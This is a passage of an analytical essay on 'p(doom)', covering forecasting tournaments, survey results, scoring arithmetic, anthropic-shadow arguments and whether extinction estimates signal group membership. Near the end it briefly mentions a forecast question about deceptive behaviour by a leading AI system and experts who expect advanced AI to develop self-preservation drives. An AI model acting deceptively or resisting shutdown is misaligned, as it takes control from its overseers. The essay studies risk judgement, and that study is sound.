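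Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two sides disagree largely about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

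The later deadline can't explain all of the difference, because the question also added disasters in which civilisation survives. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the years, they would have put the chance of one of these disasters by 2100 at about 2.7%, more than 20 times their 0.12%. They must expect most of the danger to come later, or think the added disasters are much more likely than the ones in the original question. Asking about extinction alone over 1,000 years would have helped to separate the two explanations.

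The sceptics and the concerned group argued about AI from different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and that a widespread species is therefore very unlikely to go extinct within decades. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. In weeks of discussion, neither group found a reason to adopt the other's reference class.

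Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, so a person's estimate depends partly on who their peers are. This could be quite reasonable. If ten people whose judgement someone trusts all become more worried, they have probably seen something worth knowing. It could also mean that people want to agree with their friends.

### One evening at Harvard

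An hour's discussion changed the views of a different kind of audience much more. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

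The question was the broadest of AI Impacts' three, on the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven probability bands. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band afterwards.

That makes the change look larger than it was. The middle bands are 20 points wide, so a few people changing their answers can shift the median into the next band, which looks like a 20-point rise. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the average rose by only six points, from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Whether people changed their answer depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

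| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this pattern if people respond sensibly to arguments, because the arguments were new to newcomers but already reflected in the views of people who knew them. This would also help explain why months of debate changed people's numbers so little in the XPT, where many of the experts had held considered views for years. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people, so it shows very little.

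But newcomers would produce the same pattern if they tended to agree with whoever spoke last. There was no control group, such as people who answered the survey twice without hearing the talk, or who heard an equally able speaker argue that the risk is small. If newcomers' estimates had dropped by 12 points after hearing the opposite case, their numbers would have depended more on the choice of speaker than on the strength of the argument. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher numbers after a talk like this, although the survey was anonymous. The audience also became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all, but greater confidence doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

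### A year of news

The two AI Impacts surveys show how researchers' forecasts changed after events rather than after arguments. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many leading researchers signed public warnings about AI. Researchers' combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But the medians on the two extinction questions that appeared in both surveys stayed at 5% and 10%, and the means moved by about one percentage point or less. The average probability given to "extremely bad" long-run effects fell from 14% to 9%.

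Neither of the repeated extinction questions had a deadline, and a researcher who expects powerful AI to arrive sooner may see no reason to think it more likely to kill everyone in the end. The answers therefore don't show that evidence doesn't change these numbers. The version with a 100-year limit would have been a better test, because an earlier arrival leaves more time for a disaster before the limit. Grace and colleagues first asked that version in 2023, so they had no earlier answers to compare.

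More people have at least heard of the danger since then. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports rising awareness among Americans, based on repeated surveys, the latest of 300 people, though it calls its method rough. But someone can be aware of a risk and still put it at one in a million. The audience at Harvard in 2026 gave a median about ten times as high as the AI researchers' in 2023. That doesn't show that opinion changed in between, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was asked to assume that nobody would interfere with the companies.

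## Whether a good forecasting record, or survival so far, vouches for the number

Since most people changed their numbers so little after arguing, a reader might prefer to check whose earlier forecasts were right. The XPT makes this possible because the same people forecast both extinction and nearer events, such as AI test scores and the price of green hydrogen. Some people also take humanity's survival so far as a sign that the risk is low.

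### Thirty-eight settled questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had settled, and the superforecasters and the experts had almost equal records on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament at 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and the experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

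In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone using the XPT's extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters', on the grounds that experts usually forecast worse. The settled questions don't support that preference. On AI the experts did better, though both groups greatly underestimated progress. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

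| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Each result was two to four times as likely on the experts' numbers. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But most of them happened because language models improved faster than expected, so their combined weight is probably closer to that of a single result.

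A reader could use even 65-to-1 odds only to decide which of the two groups to trust more. Any weighted average of their medians, 3% and 0.38%, falls between those two figures, so it would be far off if the real risk of extinction from AI were 20% or one in a million.

On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

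Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule. Applied to extinction, the no-change rule would forecast survival every year and be right until the year humanity died out, so a good record may not show that a forecaster can judge the risk of extinction.

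### What a correlation of zero can show

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the accuracy of the tournament's best forecasters doesn't support either a low p(doom) or a high one.

The result doesn't show that skill and views on extinction are unrelated. Even with all 169 participants, the correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Each person answered only some of the short-range questions, so the scores partly reflect luck, which makes a real relationship look weaker. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was chance, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only 0.15. The participants were also mostly good forecasters, and differences within a selected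 group are harder to detect.

The scores combine AI with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, too. Someone might understand AI very well and have a mediocre record overall.

More questions settle in 2030. They cover spending on computer research, the share of adults in work in rich countries, global temperatures, and deaths from nuclear weapons. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. Once the 2030 questions settle, the institute will be able to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on extinction, though that period is much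 shorter than the one to 2100.

### How many questions it takes to catch an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even an enormously long record could not help. They imagined two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does the same but never reports less than 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. How many questions would each have to answer for F to have a 95% chance of the better score?

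Their answer was about a hundred million with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. They concluded that a habit of overestimating the probability of very rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

G loses something only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below his floor. Averaged over all questions, with *ε* for the floor of 1%, his expected loss is

Log score: about *ε*²/4 = 0.000025

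Brier score: *ε*³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

These tiny differences have to stand out from luck. If *v* is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on one question, the number of questions needed is

*N* = 1.645² × *v* / (expected loss)²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95%. With different questions, F's luck and G's luck are separate, so *v* is twice the variance of a single score. That variance is 0.25 for the log score and about 0.039 for the Brier score. The result is about 2 billion questions with the log score and 2 trillion with the Brier score.

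Narayanan and Kapoor derive their figures in a footnote by the same reasoning, but they leave out the constants and take the variance to be about 0.1 for both scores. Their Brier figure is still right to within a factor of two. They underestimate the log figure by a factor of about twenty, so their argument is stronger than they claimed if the forecasters do answer different questions.

However, a tournament can give everyone the same questions. F and G then give identical answers to 99% of them, so luck on those questions affects both scores equally. Their scores can differ only on the rare events, and the organisers could ask only about those.

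| Test | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, any probability | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, any probability | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all with true chances under 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last row is approximate because only about five in a thousand such events would happen. Still, a tournament of a thousand questions is large but possible. Most of the difficulty in the thought experiment comes from how the test is set up.

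G's error is also mild. When the true chance is below 1%, it averages 0.5%, so his forecast is typically about twice as high as it should be. Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, and that error is easier to detect. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and her forecasts are right, the chance that none of them happens is only 4.9%. By the same reasoning, about 100 events that all fail to happen would cast doubt on forecasts of 3%, and about 790 would cast doubt on forecasts of 0.38%.

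The opposite mistake is even easier to catch with the log score. A forecaster who says one in a million when the truth is 1% loses about eight times as much per question, on average, as one who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this difference gives unsure forecasters a reason to lean towards the top of their range. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

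This arithmetic doesn't address their other objection, that forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe her. A forecaster's answers to a thousand questions about rare floods, bankruptcies and equipment failures could show that she handles small probabilities well, but not that she knows how likely extinction is, or even whether its probability is small.

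Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill depends on the subject. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) discusses long-range political forecasts in which experts on nuclear proliferation beat the comparison group at every threshold for raising an alarm, while experts on changes to national borders did not.

### Tetlock, Taleb and the size of the disaster

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb has been a harsh critic of Philip Tetlock's research, which produced the term "superforecaster". He objected in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) that researchers treat skill at yes-or-no questions as a stand-in for skill at judging how much harm or benefit an event will bring. In 2022 he and two co-authors called superforecasting of extreme risks a "masquerade".

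Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the forecasting tournaments were never meant to assess extreme risks. US intelligence agencies had paid for them to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon be settled. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. But the organisers had deliberately picked questions about events that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening.

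This record is impressive, but it contains almost nothing about rare events. F and G would give the same answers to questions in that range, so we could not tell them apart however many such questions we asked. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. They add that nobody knows how rare events must be before this happens, because nobody has tested it.

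Taleb's main argument is mathematical. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write *P*(*K*) for the chance that some harm, such as a death toll, exceeds a threshold *K*. The expected harm from events above the threshold is

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards

A yes-or-no forecast gives only *P*(*K*). The integral depends on how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows, and it can be far larger than the first term. Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. Above that level, doubling the death toll divides the probability of exceeding it by eight for the first disease and by a little more than two for the second. (The probability falls as *x* to the power −*α*, with *α* at 3 and 1.1.) The expected toll from outbreaks that large is then 15,000 deaths for the first disease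 and 110,000 for the second. A forecaster who says 1% for both is exactly right, but those forecasts don't show which disease has the higher expected toll.

If *α* is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite expected toll. Taleb and colleagues estimate that *α* is well below 1 for pandemics and wars. They also show that when *α* is this low, a small error in a probability can lead to a huge error in the corresponding harm. If *α* is 0.5, for example, an error of a factor of two in the probability becomes an error of a factor of four in the death toll.

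The argument is much stronger for large disasters than for extinction. When the threshold is the death of everyone, no larger death toll is possible, so the integral is zero and the expected number of deaths from extinction is the population times the probability. The argument does apply to estimates for the death of "at least a tenth of humanity", which the XPT also collected, because the death of a tenth and the death of everyone count as the same event.

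Tetlock and colleagues' best reply is that without at least a rough judgement of probability, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and his co-authors recommend strong precautions against risks that could spread through a whole system, but they agree that some claims of risk are frivolous, so someone has to decide which ones are.

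By their own figures, however, forecasting skill is of little help to a very cautious decision-maker. Using rough estimates of superforecasters' ability, they calculate that someone who relies on superforecasters and is content to catch half of all real threats would raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for someone relying on ordinary forecasters. Catching 99% of real threats would raise those false alarm rates to 90% and 96%. With extinction at stake, most people would want to catch close to 99%.

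Some of the exchange was less informative. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to disclose the results of his investment strategy. Taleb and colleagues answered that one track record proves nothing in general, and asked why superforecasters weren't rich. They also asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% had ever made a practical difference. That refinement would matter to someone whose threshold for acting was 16%, but they are right that such cases must be uncommon.

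### What survival shows

In a footnote, Tetlock and colleagues remark that nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war. The same is true of extinction. If people are still alive in 2100, those who gave low estimates will probably say that events have proved them right, but people may have survived a high risk by luck.

But survival hardly separates a forecast of 1% from one of 10%, and it does little better with 1% and 20%, where it favours the lower forecast by only

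0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24

Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 55% chance. If the same risks applied to every century, humanity would have to survive about 14 centuries before the evidence favoured the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

For natural dangers, the record is much longer than that. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reason from the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the annual risk of extinction had been one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. At one in 87,000, it would have been about 10%. So the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The longer history of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely limit to one in 870,000, or about 0.01% a century.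 The XPT's estimate of 0.004% for natural extinction by 2100 is well below that limit.

These limits apply only to dangers people have faced all along. People have survived 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, but for nearly all of that time there were no nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, so their survival is no evidence about the risk from any of these.

Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues that 62 years without a nuclear war should modestly lower people's estimates of the risk. The chance of going 62 years without one is 94% if the annual risk is 0.1%, 54% if it is 1%, and 4% if it is 5%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a 5% risk but does little to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Dynomight compares relying on this record to juggling chainsaws for a few months and concluding from being unhurt that it must be safe. Being unhurt is some evidence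 of safety, but there were already much stronger reasons to think juggling chainsaws is dangerous.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers have argued that survival is not evidence at all, because nobody could have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that planet-destroying events could be common even though life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years. Even if such events sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to wonder how common they are would be on one of the few planets that had escaped.

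In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom extend this to disasters that people might survive. The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that would have left no observers to look back on it. For example, a 100-kilometre asteroid can't have hit Earth in the last million years, or we wouldn't be here. They argue that estimates of risk based on the historical record are therefore too low, and that the worse the disaster, the larger the error. Ćirković had published an early version in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

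In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Among worlds that still have people at the end of the period, the share with an eruption behind them is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The survivors would find eruptions in about 9% of past periods, even though the real chance in each period was 50%, 5.5 times as high. For disasters that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues say people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

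The calculation correctly works out what survivors would see from the real chance of an eruption. But Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that people need to do the reverse and estimate the chance from what they see.

Suppose that the record covers 11 periods and shows one eruption, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Humanity again has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The table shows how probable the record is under each hypothesis.

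| What happened | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| There was exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The middle row contains the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with a single eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are common, so it seems to favour the higher rate. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely if eruptions are rare. Together, these facts favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, exactly as they would if eruptions could never have killed anyone. Thomas calls leaving out the top row a form of base-rate neglect, like interpreting a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

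The two effects always cancel in this model. The probability of seeing *k* eruptions in *n* periods and surviving them all is the ordinary probability of *k* eruptions times 0.1ᵏ. The factor 0.1ᵏ doesn't depend on the chance of an eruption, so it isn't evidence for one value of that chance over another.

Thomas argues that our survival can be evidence that eruptions are rare, even though we could not have found ourselves extinct. Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who was never in danger and who studies Earth's history. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so she could plainly treat their survival as such evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about the planet as Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for Jack to reach a different conclusion merely because he is Jack.

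The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If surviving gave her no evidence about which gun she had, she would have no reason to keep the same gun for the second round. But players who always switch survive both rounds about once in 1,000 games, while players who keep the same gun survive both about half the time. A commenter who had defended the anthropic shadow later withdrew the argument.

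This is a strong but not conclusive case against ignoring survival. Thomas acknowledges that the analysis depends on a disputed view of how people should reason about chance when the number of people who ever live depends on the outcome. According to the forum post, the shadow returns if there are very many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. The post argues that there is no good reason to make that comparison, and it is hard even to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens.

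For natural risks, the dispute makes little practical difference. Tegmark and Bostrom found a way to put an upper limit on the risk without relying on Earth's survival. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests with 95% confidence that such disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas's simpler calculation, which does count survival as evidence, gives once every 4.5 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise concluded that this kind of selection bias was unlikely to change their limits.

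Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit doesn't cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. They make an exception for particle accelerators, because cosmic rays produce similar collisions naturally and much more often. AI has no comparable natural experiment.

### Near misses

Even if a disaster has never happened, people can count its near misses. Ćirković and colleagues describe the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago as perhaps the one natural catastrophe that nearly ended humanity, since it may have left only about 1,000 people alive. More recent near misses have involved nuclear weapons. The forum post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* reports that other fields have around 100 near misses for every accident. It concludes that nuclear war was very likely and that we live in an improbable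 world where it didn't happen.

That conclusion depends on how many close calls there were. If each had a 1% chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all of them without war is 82% for 20 close calls, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. The post assumes that there were many more than anyone knows about. It also takes the 1% from other kinds of accident, so the reference class problem arises again.

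Even a long list of near misses is less alarming than it looks, because each one that ended peacefully is also evidence that such crises tend to end peacefully. Ćirković and colleagues' model for a series of disasters includes both effects. Suppose that in each of *N* years there may be a nuclear crisis, that *k* of those years had one, and that none led to war. If someone starts with no opinion about how common crises are or how often they lead to war, treating every value as equally likely, her estimate for next year should be

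chance of war = [(*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2)] × [1/(*k* + 2)]

Each near miss raises the first factor, the chance of a crisis, and lowers the second, the chance that a crisis leads to war. The estimate is 0.65% with no crises in 75 years, 1.2% with ten, and 1.3% with one every year. So near misses can at most double the estimate in this model.

Another forum discussion, *nuclear war anthropics*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed many of each other's cities and left survivors elsewhere. Those survivors could look back on the war, so the anthropic shadow can't explain why our history contains no such war. If the world had come very close to nuclear war hundreds of times, at least a limited one would probably have happened.

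We can learn more from the details of a near miss than from the number of near misses. The post on close calls gives William Bassett, an American officer, most of the credit for preventing a nuclear launch in October 1962. If an investigation showed that most officers in his position would have gone ahead, and that nothing else would have stopped them, the risk that night was far higher than 1 in 100. The risk was much lower if several other safeguards would still have had to fail.

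## Whether the number marks group membership

Neither a good forecasting record nor humanity's survival so far can show whose extinction estimate is right, so people can state almost any number with little risk of embarrassment. Some critics suspect that many people use their number to show which side they are on. Isaac King, in the forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, calls p(doom) a *shibboleth*, a word that members of a group use to recognise each other. King thinks many people now give a high number to signal belonging or to start a conversation, which makes the actual probability harder to discuss. King labels the post "complete speculation", informed partly by arguments on Twitter.

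In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that claiming a high p(doom) "seems to have become" a way to signal identity and commitment to the cause. They describe the AI safety community as rather insular, but they offer no evidence that its members state numbers they don't believe.

Yudkowsky, whose own figure of at least 95% is among the highest, makes a similar complaint. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says he spent two decades telling people at parties to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" (guesses about when powerful AI will arrive). Just as they seemed to be listening, he says, they invented p(doom) and traded that instead. He compares the number's social role to that of "some sort of weird astrological sign".

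### Yudkowsky's objections and the replies

The astrological sign is the last of Yudkowsky's five objections. His first is that a useful probability of doom has to depend on what people do about AI. He adds that people who give the same number may have very different models of what will happen, that forcing rough intuitions into numbers may distort them, and that most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful answer. Finally, he thinks the number's social role makes it harder to think freely about the factual questions that should come first.

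The second objection helps explain how someone's number could lead others to place them in the wrong camp. In an example from a comment on King's post, Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely take power from humanity, and neither is especially worried that it will kill everyone. Alice says 90% because she counts the loss of power as doom, while Bob says 5% because he counts only killing everyone. Anyone who hears only the numbers will take them for opponents, although they expect much the same future.

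Several commenters on Yudkowsky's thread defended the estimates. One thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without giving an overall probability, and pointed out that Yudkowsky has strong opinions about that risk himself. Another argued that people who work on preventing a takeover need rough probabilities for different situations, such as a responsible company having a three-year lead.

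For example, suppose one project would cut the risk from 40% to 36% if companies are racing each other, and another would cut it from 10% to 5% if a careful company is far ahead. If the two situations are equally likely, the second project does more good, because it reduces the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2 for the first. If a race is three times as likely as a clear lead, the first does more good, with a reduction of 3 points compared with 1.25. This example is a good defence of using numbers, but it supports Yudkowsky's first objection, because the useful numbers are the conditional ones.

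A third commenter said that numbers make claims clearer and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Another replied by comparing a p(doom) to an average. Two people who each report an average of seven may think they agree even if they averaged entirely different numbers. That is a reason to ask how someone reached a number, but only a weak objection to giving one.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, why one policy had to be enough, and whether "prevent" meant a remaining risk of 10%, 1% or zero. A preferred policy can also mark group membership, since someone who answers "a permanent worldwide halt" shows which side she is on. At the Harvard event, where estimates varied widely, Kestin and Soares found that 96% of the 89 people agreed afterwards that reducing the risk should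 be a global priority. Agreement on the priority was therefore a more widely shared marker in that group than any particular number.

Some people refuse to answer. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, told an interviewer that he wasn't confident in his number and that asking people for off-the-cuff figures gives the false impression that the figures matter a lot.

### Low numbers as badges

Either a high or a low number can show loyalty to a side. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, that the probability is effectively zero. Field also observes that online debate has begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists".

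Refusing to accept any number can also mark group membership. King complains that many people who want faster AI development dismiss p(doom) as made up, although they presumably accept probabilities in everyday life. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread disliked how often people at each end of the scale recommend ignoring those at the other end. King recalls a Twitter post joking that effective altruists would exclude anyone whose number was too low, but could not find it again.

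A number can mark group membership only among people who roughly agree on which numbers are high, and outsiders may not know what a number is meant to signal. When Lina Khan gave 15%, she meant it as an optimist's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit at around 0.015%.

### Telling a badge from a belief

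A person's p(doom) is a good clue to which group they belong to. At the end of the eight-week collaboration between worried experts and sceptics, the two groups' medians were 20% and 0.12%, so a listener could guess most participants' side from their number. But a sincere belief can identify a group just as well. For example, belief in God is a good clue to whether someone goes to church, and most churchgoers who profess that belief are sincere.

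A group could affect a person's number in at least three ways. She might privately believe 5% but say 20% to please her friends. She might never have worked out a number, and guess one that people like her usually give. Or she might sincerely believe 20% because she has spent years among people who believe it. Only the first answer is insincere, though the second also provides very little evidence about the risk.

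If people use these numbers to show which group they belong to, their answers should change with the audience. Someone who believes the probability of extinction is 5% might say 20% to worried friends and 2% to sceptical colleagues. The gap between groups' answers should also shrink when people have a reason to be accurate. A person's number should be a better predictor of which side they support than of what they do.

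Conduct is a useful test of whether people mean their figures only if we know what they think their actions will achieve. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% but were still developing AI at full speed. They could still have meant what they said. Suppose an executive thinks the risk is 24% if her company continues and 25% if it stops, because less careful rivals would take its place. She can sincerely believe these figures and carry on. Her reasoning may be self-serving, but her conduct doesn't show that she is lying about the risk. Likewise, Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, while Hubinger, who publicly agreed about the danger, kept working there.

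### When researchers paid partisans to be accurate

Political scientists have studied a similar problem. American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under a Republican president. When a survey asked whether it had fallen, over 80% of strong Republicans said yes, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may really have believed that unemployment hadn't fallen, or they may not have wanted to credit the other party.

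*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested this with two national surveys, which 618 people completed in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey asked five factual questions on topics such as unemployment, the federal debt and how many people lacked health insurance. The researchers offered some people $1 for each correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second. In the second, they instead told another group that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was really important to be accurate.

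The table shows how often supporters of each party made errors that suited their own side or the other side. If party loyalty had no effect, the two kinds of error should be about equally common. (The last column can differ slightly from the others because of rounding.)

| Group | Errors that suit own party | Errors that suit the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both surveys, no incentive | 39.6% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
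| Both surveys, payment | 34.8% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |
| 2008 only, no incentive | 38.3% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| 2008 only, payment | 34.1% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |
| 2008 only, appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |

Payment removed almost half of the partisan difference across the two surveys. In 2008, asking people to be accurate reduced the difference about as much as paying them $2 per answer. These estimates are imprecise, however. The combined reduction is only about twice its standard error, and the two 2008 reductions are even smaller relative to theirs.

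Some of the bias may come from guessing. Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and assumes it is high because a Republican is president. If she had more reason to be accurate, she might notice that this is a poor way to guess. But the incentives reduced bias mainly among people who were well informed about politics, who had shown the most bias when there were no incentives. They had no effect on people who knew little about politics. If the same is true of AI risk, the experts who know the arguments best may also be the most likely to give answers that suit their side.

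In 2008, the researchers also mentioned President Bush in every question they asked a random half of the people. This roughly halved the effect of the incentives, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The word "p(doom)" might have a similar effect by reminding people which camp they belong to.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for correct answers, and Prior and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent with their own. Other evidence suggests that partisans often mean what they say. Dolan (2025) reports a study in which the political scientist Matthew Graham found that the gap between the parties' views of the economy after Donald Trump's return to the presidency may reflect sincere differences in judgement. *Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman, 2022) critically examines the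 claim that partisans' survey answers are insincere. One problem with payment is that it can encourage people to give the answer they think the researcher will mark as correct, even if they believe something else.

### Why the test is hard to copy

No researcher can pay people for the correct probability of extinction, because nobody knows it. Paying them to match other forecasters, which is called reciprocal scoring, could make their answers less sincere. A worried person scored against other worried people would earn the most by repeating her camp's number, which is also what she would do to signal membership. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, but it had no unpaid group, so its results can't show whether the payments made people more or less sincere.

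The appeal for accuracy would be easier to copy, since it costs nothing. A researcher could ask a random half of a group to set aside what their colleagues think and give their honest estimate. This appeal would probably be weaker than the one in 2008, because Prior and colleagues promised to tell people how many questions they had got right, and nobody can do that for extinction.

Researchers could also pay for accurate forecasts of nearer events. A good candidate is the 2030 question about deceptive behaviour by a leading company's AI system. The worried experts gave this about twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Researchers could offer a random half of each group money for accuracy. If the gap between the groups were smaller in the paid half, that would suggest that people exaggerate to suit their side. But it would not show that they exaggerate about extinction, where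 loyalty might matter more and feedback is impossible.

### What the surveys and transcripts show

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people who received the invitation, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Despite its title, the survey did not ask for anyone's p(doom). The answers formed two clusters. People in one tended to see AI as a tool that humans can control. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off badly behaved AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation, and thought that AI researchers should worry about catastrophe.

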